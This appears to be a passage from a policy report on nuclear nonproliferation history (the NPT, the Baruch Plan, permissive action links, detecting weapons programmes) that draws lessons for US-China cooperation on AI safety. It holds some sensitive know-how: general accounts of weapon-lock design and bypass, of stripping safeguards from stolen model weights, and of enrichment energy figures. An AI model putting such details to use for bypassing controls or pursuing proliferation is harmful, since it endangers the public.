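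Accounts differ on what happened next. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, writes that Johnson and his advisers rejected the September text at Camp David on 1 and 2 October (Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*). Johnson wanted a treaty, but he refused to act as if the Atlantic alliance did not exist. Alberque writes that the Americans hesitated, sent Rusk to get further assurances from Gromyko, and approved a joint draft in mid-October. A second Soviet document, *Reception of the US Chargé d'Affaires in the USSR (Gatry)* (1966), supports Timerbaev's account. On 18 November Gromyko complained to an American diplomat in Moscow that the latest American wording covered only individual countries and ignored groups of them. He would have had no reason to complain if Washington had kept the September text.

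In early December the negotiators settled on a ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, had apparently suggested the phrase weeks earlier. The wording ruled out the fleet without mentioning alliances, which spared the West Germans a public humiliation. Willy Brandt, foreign minister in the government that had just taken office in Bonn, told the American ambassador that Germany did not want to possess nuclear weapons. NATO ministers considered the two articles that month and set up a permanent nuclear planning group.

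The Americans still wanted to be sure that Moscow would not later use the treaty against NATO. On 28 April 1967 they gave the Soviet delegation the same answers they had given their allies. They explained that the treaty would cover warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carry them. It would not restrict joint planning, or the stationing of American weapons in allied countries as long as the United States kept control of them. A future federal Europe could inherit the British or French arsenal. Both sides also understood that the treaty would stop applying once a general war began.

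Alberque says that the Soviet side received these answers without comment. Timerbaev, who was there, remembers that Moscow replied on 27 May, refusing to be bound by the American view and objecting to the point about a federal Europe. Moscow did not object to stationing weapons or joint planning. Timerbaev explains that the Soviet Union had its own interest in keeping weapons on its allies' territory. When Rusk presented the same interpretation to the Senate in July 1968, Moscow did not respond.

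The treaty does not explicitly approve NATO's arrangements, which survived because the Soviet Union chose not to challenge them. Selezneva's description, "an agreement to disagree", seems about right. Russia has claimed since 2014 that the arrangements violate the treaty. Alberque has a strong reply based on the bargaining history, but there would be less need for it if the negotiators had written the point into the treaty.

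### What Articles I and II forbid

In Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly. It also promises not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

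The ban on transfers has no exceptions, so the United States may not give a finished warhead to any country, even Britain. The ban on assistance is much narrower, because it covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. American scientists can legally help Britain design warheads under the 1958 agreement, since Britain already counts as a nuclear-weapon state. China also counts as one, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. Moscow could therefore have resumed helping Chinese warhead designers after the treaty took effect without breaking Article I.

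The NPT also places no general duty on the superpowers to refrain from assisting each other's nuclear weapons programs. If an American president had decided to help Soviet engineers improve their warheads, American secrecy law would have stood in the way, but the treaty would not. Even the ban on giving the rival a complete weapon looks like a by-product, since the negotiators chose the words "any recipient whatsoever" to deal with a NATO fleet. In the Soviet records of the talks, neither Gromyko nor Rusk asks for a promise that the two countries will not help each other, and each country was already withholding that help.

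The United States and China could use the NPT as a precedent for a promise to keep certain military AI systems from third parties, but it offers very little support for a promise not to help each other develop them.

In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise in turn not to accept the weapons from anyone, make them, or seek or receive help in making them. The negotiators also had to decide how early the ban should begin. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have prohibited even preparations for making a bomb. Sweden, which had done weapons research and could produce the necessary material, disliked this. Its representative, Alva Myrdal, pointed out that many steps lie between early research and a decision to build. The final text bans manufacture but does not mention preparation, so a country can come quite close to having a bomb without clearly violating the treaty.

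The drafters were stricter about explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Brazil and India wanted the treaty to allow them, but nobody could show how a peaceful nuclear explosive differed from a bomb. Both articles therefore cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons.

Timerbaev points out that Article II does not expressly forbid a non-nuclear state from helping another country get the bomb. Such help was plausible, because Norway had already supplied Israel's nuclear programme with heavy water, which some reactors need. Several governments tried to address the gap at a review conference in 1980, but most did not want to reopen the text. Timerbaev says that states came to accept an unwritten duty not to give such help.

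### What the other states received

In August 1967, the superpowers presented identical drafts to the negotiating committee in Geneva, with Article III, on inspections, left blank. Governments then argued for months over who would inspect whom before agreeing that IAEA safeguards would apply to the non-nuclear states. The treaty provides no inspections to check that the nuclear powers keep their promises under Article I.

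In 1965, a Soviet diplomat had suggested to Rusk that the two countries leave verification to their intelligence services. Rusk thought this unfair because Washington lacked the advantages in Moscow that Moscow had in the United States. He said that Moscow learned 97% of what it needed from the openness of American society, another 2% from officials who couldn't keep their mouths shut, and the last 1% from spies.

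The states that gave up the bomb wanted something in return for accepting inspections and a permanently lower status. Article IV of the treaty recognises their right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to help one another do so. This continued the sharing of civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, now with safeguards. In June 1968 the UN Security Council also adopted a resolution, drafted by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, that offered these states some assurance against nuclear attack.

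Article VI deals with the nuclear powers' own weapons. Many non-nuclear states had wanted disarmament first, or at least an end to the production of fissile material, and Gromyko had told Rusk that India's conditions were impossible. The non-nuclear states obtained a promise that all parties would negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm, but the article sets no numbers or deadline. Timerbaev nevertheless believes that the non-nuclear states would have refused to renounce the bomb without it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude such negotiations as well as begin them.

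The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

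## What made that agreement possible, and how well did it hold?

In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, which was much more ambitious than the NPT. It would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international body so that no country could build bombs, including the United States, which already had them. By the time the two governments presented their joint draft of the NPT, they had come close to war over Berlin and Cuba, so growing trust is a poor explanation for the later success.

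### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The plan began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied its main idea, which was that an international Atomic Development Authority should control the plants, materials and processes needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that this scheme relied more on ownership than on inspection. A government would find it hard to divert plutonium from a reactor that the authority ran.

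The report left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of Moscow. Bernard Baruch, the adviser whom President Truman sent to the United Nations, insisted on adding them. On 14 June 1946 he called for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators and said that no country should be able to block it with a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union relied on that veto because most UN members sided with the United States.

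The two governments also disagreed about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took hold, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Until then it would keep its bombs, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would give up the chance to make any. Soviet negotiators replied that talks could not be fair while one side could use its atomic monopoly to coerce the others. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban the bomb first and only afterwards consider how to verify compliance. American officials were sending their wartime army home and saw the bomb as their counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, so they would not give it up in return for an unverified promise.

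The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

The Soviet complaint about a monopoly was fair, but Stalin had other reasons to refuse. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to show how carefully they managed appearances. In October 1946 one of their scientific advisers warned that Moscow seemed to oppose the very idea of verification. Molotov then asked to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. Forty years later, Gromyko was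 certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

Hatz's lesson for AI, that rivals will reject a one-sided plan, is sound, but it understates how hard the problem was in 1946. A fairer plan would probably have failed too, because Truman wanted to keep his atomic bombs and Stalin was determined to get his own.

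### What the later agreement left alone

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, which the NPT did not limit. This made it far easier to reach than the other agreements the two governments attempted.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study from an American defence research organisation, compares three such attempts. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country could fly over the other to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviet Union, a closed society facing an open one, had much more to lose from being photographed and turned him down. Both countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and CNA counts this moratorium as a partial success that later failed. The only attempt it counts as a clear success is the understanding about NATO's nuclear weapons that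 led to the NPT. That understanding mostly concerned what the rivals would do for other countries, whereas Open Skies would have exposed their own forces and the moratorium restricted their own weapons.

By 1968 the two governments also offered protection, which neither had done in 1946. Each was the patron of many non-nuclear states, and the Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that these states could do without a bomb if they were certain that "their" superpower would defend them against the other one. The Cold War rivalry therefore gave both governments influence over the countries they wanted to restrain.

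### A cartel that most members join willingly

Scholars used to explain the NPT either as a cartel, in which two strong states imposed unequal rules on weak ones, or as a grand bargain, in which the weaker states freely gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) argues that neither explanation works without the other. The argument rests on a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

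The argument begins with the states that have no bomb, most of which would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than many. They will go without as long as others do. A few states want the bomb regardless, and if they succeed, their neighbours lose their reason for holding back and the voluntary part of the arrangement starts to break down.

The superpowers can prevent this by coercing the few, for instance with sanctions or by threatening to withdraw protection. But coercion takes so much effort and so many resources that even a superpower can use it on only a handful of countries at once, not dozens. Enforcement is therefore practical because most countries are willing to comply, and it makes it safe for them to keep complying.

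Both superpowers had to take part in enforcement. If Washington alone pressured a would-be nuclear state, Moscow could offer that state protection and gain a client. Each government would make the sacrifices enforcement required only if it expected the other not to exploit them. Coe and Vaynman call this arrangement collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and placed the burden on other countries.

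Coe and Vaynman argue that the rivals waited until the 1960s because each had seen advantages in letting certain clients acquire nuclear weapons. In their account, both superpowers became more willing to take on the burdens of enforcement after dealing with France and China as nuclear-armed allies, since France quarrelled with the rest of NATO and China with Moscow.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it, and report that the reactions fit the theory's predictions. They also document the collusion directly. The superpowers pressed reluctant governments to accept the treaty, responded to each other's suspicions about third countries, and did not try to help or reassure states seeking a bomb. The last finding is the most telling, because in the Cold War either superpower could usually expect its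 rival to befriend any government it was pressuring.

### Nuti's objection

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts their account of how the collusion began. He argues in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, that the French and Chinese quarrels may have influenced the change but did not cause it. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory.

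While the United States was safe from attack, it could put missiles in Europe and even give allies some control over them at little risk to itself. In 1960 a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe and found that American control over the weapons there had become dangerously weak. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally's mistake might lead to an attack on one of them, and Washington wanted to make all the decisions itself. The two superpowers now needed to stabilise Europe, and above all to keep the bomb from West Germany. Nuti sees non-proliferation as partly a result of that wider settlement.

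The Soviet evidence supports him on West Germany. Gromyko kept raising it in the 1966 talks, and Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said the NPT "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would bring a danger of world war.

Nuti's other point, about strategic parity, holds better if parity means mutual vulnerability rather than equal forces. The United States still had a large lead in long-range missiles when negotiators settled Articles I and II in 1966, so equal forces came too late to explain the agreement. Vulnerability came earlier, because the Soviet Union could make a nuclear war unbearable with fewer missiles than the United States had.

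Nuti seems to explain better why the rivals wanted an agreement, while Coe and Vaynman seem to explain better how it could work afterwards. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, asks how Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which collusion starts in the mid-1960s, fits with the rivals' earlier cooperation. The rivals had already created the IAEA together in 1957 and agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

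The disagreement affects how soon rivals could repeat the achievement. Two rivals might learn to restrain third parties fairly early if bad experiences with allies are enough, but if Nuti is right, each must first feel exposed to disaster.

### Did they enforce it together?

Before the treaty existed, President Kennedy tried to enlist Moscow against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to negotiate limits on nuclear testing and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev brushed the subject aside.

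The two men could talk about other nuclear matters. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes them discussing peaceful nuclear explosions while American and Soviet athletes raced, and the test ban followed within weeks. Khrushchev had already withdrawn his nuclear advisers from China and was quarrelling openly with Mao. Even so, he would not join the Americans against another communist state, which would probably have badly damaged his standing among his remaining allies. China tested its bomb the next year.

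Joint enforcement worked much better on South Africa. In the summer of 1977 the Soviet Union learned that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and it told the United States. In the traditional account, a Soviet satellite passed over the site on 3 July and Moscow shared the news a few weeks later. According to War on the Rocks, a spy most probably found the site first. Moscow probably risked exposing him by sharing the information, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. The United States and several allies pressed South Africa to call off the test, and in August President Carter announced that he had received assurances that no test would take place.

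The pressure prevented a test but did not end the programme. South Africa did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a nuclear explosion. It later built six bombs, then dismantled them at the end of the Cold War. South Africa was also an unusually easy target because few governments wanted to defend the apartheid regime, so Washington and Moscow gave up little by acting together.

India was a harder case because Moscow valued its relationship with India. When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had already signed the NPT, so an Indian test was less likely to encourage Bonn to seek nuclear weapons, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The United States treated Pakistan in much the same way. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistani help. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the United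 States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that both superpowers treated non-proliferation as a luxury to pursue when nothing more urgent was at stake. That describes these two cases well, though it is a little harsh given how much effort both governments put into the treaty.

The Indian test led the main exporters of nuclear equipment, including the Soviet Union, to begin meeting in London, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had made its plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, supposedly for peaceful purposes. Carl Robichaud, in *Asterisk*, describes the group's voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports and a separate "trigger list" of items that a country could export only under IAEA safeguards. France took part even though it had not joined the NPT. Unlike CoCom, which existed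 to keep technology from the Soviet Union, the group included Moscow among the sellers deciding what to withhold from others.

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel to regulate nuclear suppliers, more of them enter the market and compete. Buyers can then play suppliers off against each other to get technology that brings them closer to a bomb. The great powers therefore try to block dangerous transfers, and their success depends partly on how power is distributed in the world.

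The export controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but a determined government could still get one. Pakistan got its bomb with the help of equipment bought from European firms, and the illicit network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan went on to supply nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Given this record, Robichaud is generous in thinking that the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan.

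### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than forecasters in the early nuclear age expected. Robichaud cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, the overwhelming majority of which treated the spread as inevitable. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons. Today nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

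McNamara's 1963 forecast of which countries would build nuclear weapons looks better than its reputation when checked country by country. Of his eight candidates, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built bombs, although only China and Israel did so within his ten-year period, and South Africa later gave its bombs up. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. He missed Pakistan and North Korea, but his more serious mistake was to expect many other countries to follow as the cost fell.

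The treaty's membership grew quickly, from 57 at the end of 1970 to 191 now (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). The regime also survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and all three gave them up. But Iraq and Iran ran secret programmes while they were members, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. The IAEA discovered how much it had missed in Iraq only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then asked members to accept stricter inspections, but it cannot impose them.

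It is very hard to say how much of the restraint was due to the treaty itself. Governments chose whether to join, and those with no wish for a bomb gave up nothing by signing, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would make the treaty look more effective than it was. Meanwhile, the superpowers protected their allies and pressured them not to build bombs, nuclear exporters tightened their rules, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Leaders who had seen what happened at Hiroshima may simply not have wanted such weapons. Robichaud thinks that most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb, and he suspects that the norm against acquiring one mattered more than any of the pressures.

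Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. But their conclusion depends on a theory of how states would have behaved without enforcement, which nobody can observe. Robichaud says about two dozen countries retain some ability to build a bomb, so technical difficulty, at least, was not what stopped them.

### Restraint after the Cold War

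Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that restraint strengthened after the Soviet Union collapsed, although it should have weakened if it depended on the two superpowers colluding. In their account, reluctant states could escape pressure during the Cold War by turning from one superpower to the other, and American policy became much more forceful once the United States had no equal. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

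This is a problem for the idea that non-proliferation depends on collusion between rivals, since one dominant power may enforce the rules better than two that compete. Coe and Vaynman could fairly reply that their model was about a world with two superpowers, and that Russia rarely tried to exploit American enforcement in the 1990s. But the finding is not reassuring now that the United States has a serious rival again. Julia Macdonald, who also reviewed their article in the 2017 forum, asked whether China would share the Soviet Union's desire to collude with Washington, a question that their theory leaves open.

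Recent signs are mostly bad. New START lapsed in February 2026, and the NPT's members ended their 2026 review conference without consensus, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The end of New START makes it harder for Washington and Moscow to claim that they are keeping their Article VI promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though it releases no country from its promise not to build or share a bomb. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, said that Russia and China were undermining sanctions they had once supported against proliferators. If so, the rivals have begun to exploit each other's enforcement, which is the danger identified in Coe and Vaynman's model.

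Pressure on non-proliferation also comes from America's allies. Dalton (2026) examines the case for "friendly proliferation", in which Washington would accept its allies having nuclear weapons, and calls it wishful thinking to expect the weapons to solve those allies' security problems. The idea still has supporters because some allies doubt American protection, as West Germans did in the 1960s. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the past success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and to bipartisan agreement, which made its promises believable abroad. Allies that are unsure whether those promises will survive the next election have more reason to want their own nuclear weapons.

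### Conditions that the nuclear history supports

Rivals have managed to keep a weapon from third parties under these conditions:

1. Both rivals already had the weapon, and the agreement let them keep it. The Baruch Plan asked one of them to stop before it had caught up.
2. Each government believed that further spread would make it less safe, even if the weapon went to its own friends.
3. The rivals had influence over the states most likely to want the weapon, usually because those states depended on one of them for protection.
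4. Most other countries were willing to go without the weapon as long as their neighbours did, so there were few to coerce.
5. Building the weapon required something scarce, and the main suppliers agreed to restrict it, including those outside the treaty.
6. Neither rival had a more urgent need for the offending state's help. This condition failed for India in 1974 and for Pakistan after 1979, and enforcement suffered both times.

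## Why did Washington share safety technology with Moscow?

In the early 1960s, American officials explained to the Soviet Union how the United States was putting locks on its nuclear weapons. The two countries nearly went to war over Cuba in the same period, and they were denying each other almost everything else of military value. Washington shared this information to protect the United States. A missile fired by a Soviet officer without orders would have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders from Moscow, and the United States might have retaliated before anyone knew the launch was unauthorized.

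A code lock on a nuclear weapon adds very little to an enemy's power, unlike a warhead design. Soviet leaders who held the code could still have attacked whenever they chose, so the United States would have lost little by helping them prevent unauthorized launches.

### How the lock works

The United States first wanted locks on its nuclear weapons because it worried that its own allies might use them without permission. In 1960, a congressional committee visiting European bases found allied pilots sitting in aircraft that were loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. At a German airfield, the story goes, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When he told the visitors he would shoot a pilot who took off without permission, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

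A nuclear weapon needs a sudden burst of electricity to fire the explosives around its core, and it builds up the charge as it is armed. A design that Agnew circulated in January 1961 put a small decoder deep inside the weapon and connected it by cable to a socket that the crew could reach. A switch in the decoder interrupted the arming circuits until someone sent the right code through the socket. A thief could have bypassed the switch only by taking the weapon apart and reassembling it.

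In June 1962, the Kennedy administration began a crash programme to fit permissive action links to American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the options that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave him in May.

The earliest locks were mechanical and had three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each hold half. Electronic locks eventually took codes of up to twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they made later weapons that break if anyone tampers with them and then have to go back to the factory.

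These locks guard against unauthorised use, whereas other devices guard against accidents. For example, designers build some parts of the firing system to fail in a fire, so that heat cannot set off the weapon. The distinction matters for AI because a system can do serious harm even when an authorised person has switched it on.

### What Moscow learned

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, dates the sharing with the Soviet Union to 1961–1963 in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Some of it was public, including a December 1962 speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, where John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.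 A Soviet engineer who heard that a coded switch could interrupt the arming circuits could have designed one without seeing an American bomb.

It is much less clear whether the Soviet Union used the idea. According to some accounts, the United States first approached the Soviets in 1971 and they were not interested, though these accounts may refer to a direct offer of design details, which goes well beyond a speech. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union relied on people watching other people. Anatoly Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implied that it had some kind of technical controls. The episode is good evidence that Washington would share safety ideas with an enemy, but not that sharing them made Soviet weapons any safer.

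### Three later attempts

Ding uses interviews and archives to compare the Soviet case with three later ones that involved more complex technology. The United States failed to share this technology with China between 1990 and 1999 and with Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but succeeded with Russia between 1994 and 2007.

He attributes the difference largely to what complex safety devices require. An engineer cannot simply attach an advanced lock to a finished bomb, because the lock has to work with the firing system and resist attempts to bypass it. Explaining how to do this may reveal how an American weapon works, and the recipient may have to reveal something about its own weapons. The work also depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from practice and cannot fully write down. They pass it on by working together, so complex safety technology is hard to share unless the two countries'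 engineers are already in regular contact.

Russia fits this explanation well. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. From 1994, the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring fissile material and on ways to verify disarmament. The laboratories agreed on security rules in advance and mostly discussed general techniques instead of particular weapon designs.

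Contact with China developed differently. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls that nuclear cooperation began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s (Hecker 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). It covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. American and Chinese weapons scientists held their own exchange only from 1994 to 1999, so they had little time to build the relationships that Ding considers necessary.

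Domestic politics is another possible explanation. A government that helps a rival with its nuclear weapons is easy for domestic opponents to attack, even if the help makes everyone safer. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange between the laboratories ended that year. But domestic politics cannot be the whole explanation, since McNaughton gave his speech less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

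American officials also worried that better locks might make Pakistan's weapons more dangerous. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that they expected Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over their launch. The American experience makes this a reasonable fear. US commanders resisted the locks for a long time, and accepted them partly because they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

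Sharing locks with Pakistan also raised a legal problem, because Article I of the NPT forbids American help with Pakistan's bombs, and a lock built into a bomb arguably counts as help. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that some officials feared the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same concern had kept the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China. Pakistan feared that Washington would hide a switch in the locks that could turn Pakistani weapons off.

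The newspaper's account supports Ding on the danger of revealing weapon designs, but four cases are too few to tell how much regular contact mattered by itself. Friendly engineers helped in Russia in the 1990s, but Russia was also no longer an active enemy, it was short of money, and Washington was afraid that someone would steal Russian nuclear material. RAND also credits earlier contact with the success in the Soviet case, which is harder to accept if a speech could convey the main idea. The Soviet case is also the only one of the four in which the United States shared safety technology with its main enemy, and that technology was simple.

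### A permissive action link for AI

No single device would do the same job for AI, although Jason Matheny's idea of an equivalent is appealing. The closest match would be a lock that stops an autonomous weapon from attacking until a human enters a code. The general idea would be easy to share, and the United States and China would both benefit if neither side's weapons could start a fight without permission.

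A thief who tampers with a nuclear weapon's lock breaks the weapon and has no other to try. But a thief who steals an AI model's weights can make as many copies as he likes and keep trying to remove the lock, using a new copy after each failure. The AI lock might therefore have to be built into the weapon's hardware, where sharing the details would reveal more about the weapon.

The other weakness is that a code controls who can start a system but not what it does afterwards. An authorized officer could launch a drone that then attacks the wrong ship. Preventing this requires more reliable software, which militaries want for winning wars as well as for avoiding accidents.

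Governments therefore have to sort AI safety knowledge by what a rival could do with it. They can share some of it as a general concept, such as how to report AI incidents. They would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how serious one must be to require a report, but neither side would need to show the other its models. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China here, because all three Chinese AI regulations it examined require some form of incident reporting.

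Sharing other safety knowledge would reveal a country's weaknesses. Suppose American and Chinese researchers wanted to work out how much damage an AI system could do to each country's power grid or telephone network. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this kind of research may require detailed knowledge of the networks. Sharing that knowledge would show each government what its rival most needs to protect.

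Sharing some safety methods would directly improve a rival's AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to give more answers like the ones rated highly. Developers use this method to make models behave better, but it also makes them more useful, and it works whatever values the raters hold. RAND notes that developers could use it to train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality.

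Researchers cannot always tell in advance which kind of knowledge their work will produce. Those in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside a model, largely to judge whether it is safe. RAND says that their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. An American official who approved sharing such research as pure safety work could unknowingly help China get around the chip controls.

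Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will probably discover much of this themselves, which weakens the case for secrecy. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a good reason to be careful with methods that improve performance, but a weak one for withholding a reporting procedure or a list of dangerous behaviours to watch for, since a rival gains little capability from either.

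Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They judge it less challenging to research verification and write shared protocols than to build shared infrastructure or evaluate models. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them reveals less, although governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. Evaluations are harder because a test for dangerous abilities can contain sensitive information, and RAND warns that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Washington and Beijing may soon exchange methods for testing models, and these need careful handling even though they are meant for safety.

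Security for model weights is a difficult case. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own security measures secret. The United States would benefit if these standards stopped criminals from stealing a powerful Chinese model. But they might also keep out American spies, so intelligence officials could have good reasons to oppose them. The early nuclear locks did not create this problem, because a lock on a Soviet bomb would not have made it much harder for the CIA to learn about the bomb.

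Pakistan's case also has a parallel in AI. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If China's military trusted its AI more, it might put AI in more weapons, including some for which the technology was still too unreliable. This risk is real but not decisive, because both militaries are adopting AI anyway. Safety help is most clearly worthwhile for systems the rival has already decided to use, just as locks made most sense for Soviet missiles that already existed.

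If Ding is right, the two countries' engineers need to be in contact well before their governments want to share anything complicated. Nuclear experts have struggled to maintain even their existing contacts. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026). Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

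Academic contact on AI has been stronger. Bucknall and colleagues find that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and stayed ahead in later years. But most of these researchers don't build military systems, and contact between weapons engineers seems to have made the difference with Russia.

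## Could a rival's AI programme be detected from outside?

A rival could probably find the largest AI data centres from outside. It could not be sure of finding smaller or hidden ones, and it would learn very little about what any of them was computing. Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to hide than people often assume. A country could hide a small uranium enrichment plant, though it would struggle to hide bomb tests, reactors or missile silos.

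### What gave nuclear weapons away

Five days after the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific. Less than three weeks later, President Truman announced the test, which Stalin had not made public. Wind carries debris from an open-air explosion across borders, so a government can detect a test without going near the site. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground after the partial test ban of 1963, but distant seismic stations recorded the tremors.

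In 1960 the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit under a secret programme called CORONA. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, after years of public alarm about a Soviet lead. Missile silos and reactors are large, stay in one place and take years to build, so analysts could watch construction from the start.

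"National technical means" is the diplomatic term for the monitoring a state does with its own satellites, seismic stations and listening posts, without access to the other side's territory. Governments routinely use photographic satellites and electronic surveillance to check compliance with arms control agreements, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many of these agreements forbid the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring, and proposes a similar rule for AI.

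In 1972, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the first limits on their countries' long-range missiles. They limited launchers rather than warheads, even though the warheads were the deadly part, because they needed limits they could check from outside, and satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile.

### The plants that are easy to miss

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit inspectors and national technical means with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. They say this worked because fissile material was hard to get and the large plants that made it were easy to see. But inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and a centrifuge plant can be very small.

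The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, as roughly enough for one bomb. Enriching that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, or 250,000 kilowatt-hours in total. Over a year, that averages 29 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles running continuously. A country with cruder machines might need several times more, but even 150 kilowatts would be hard to notice on a national grid.

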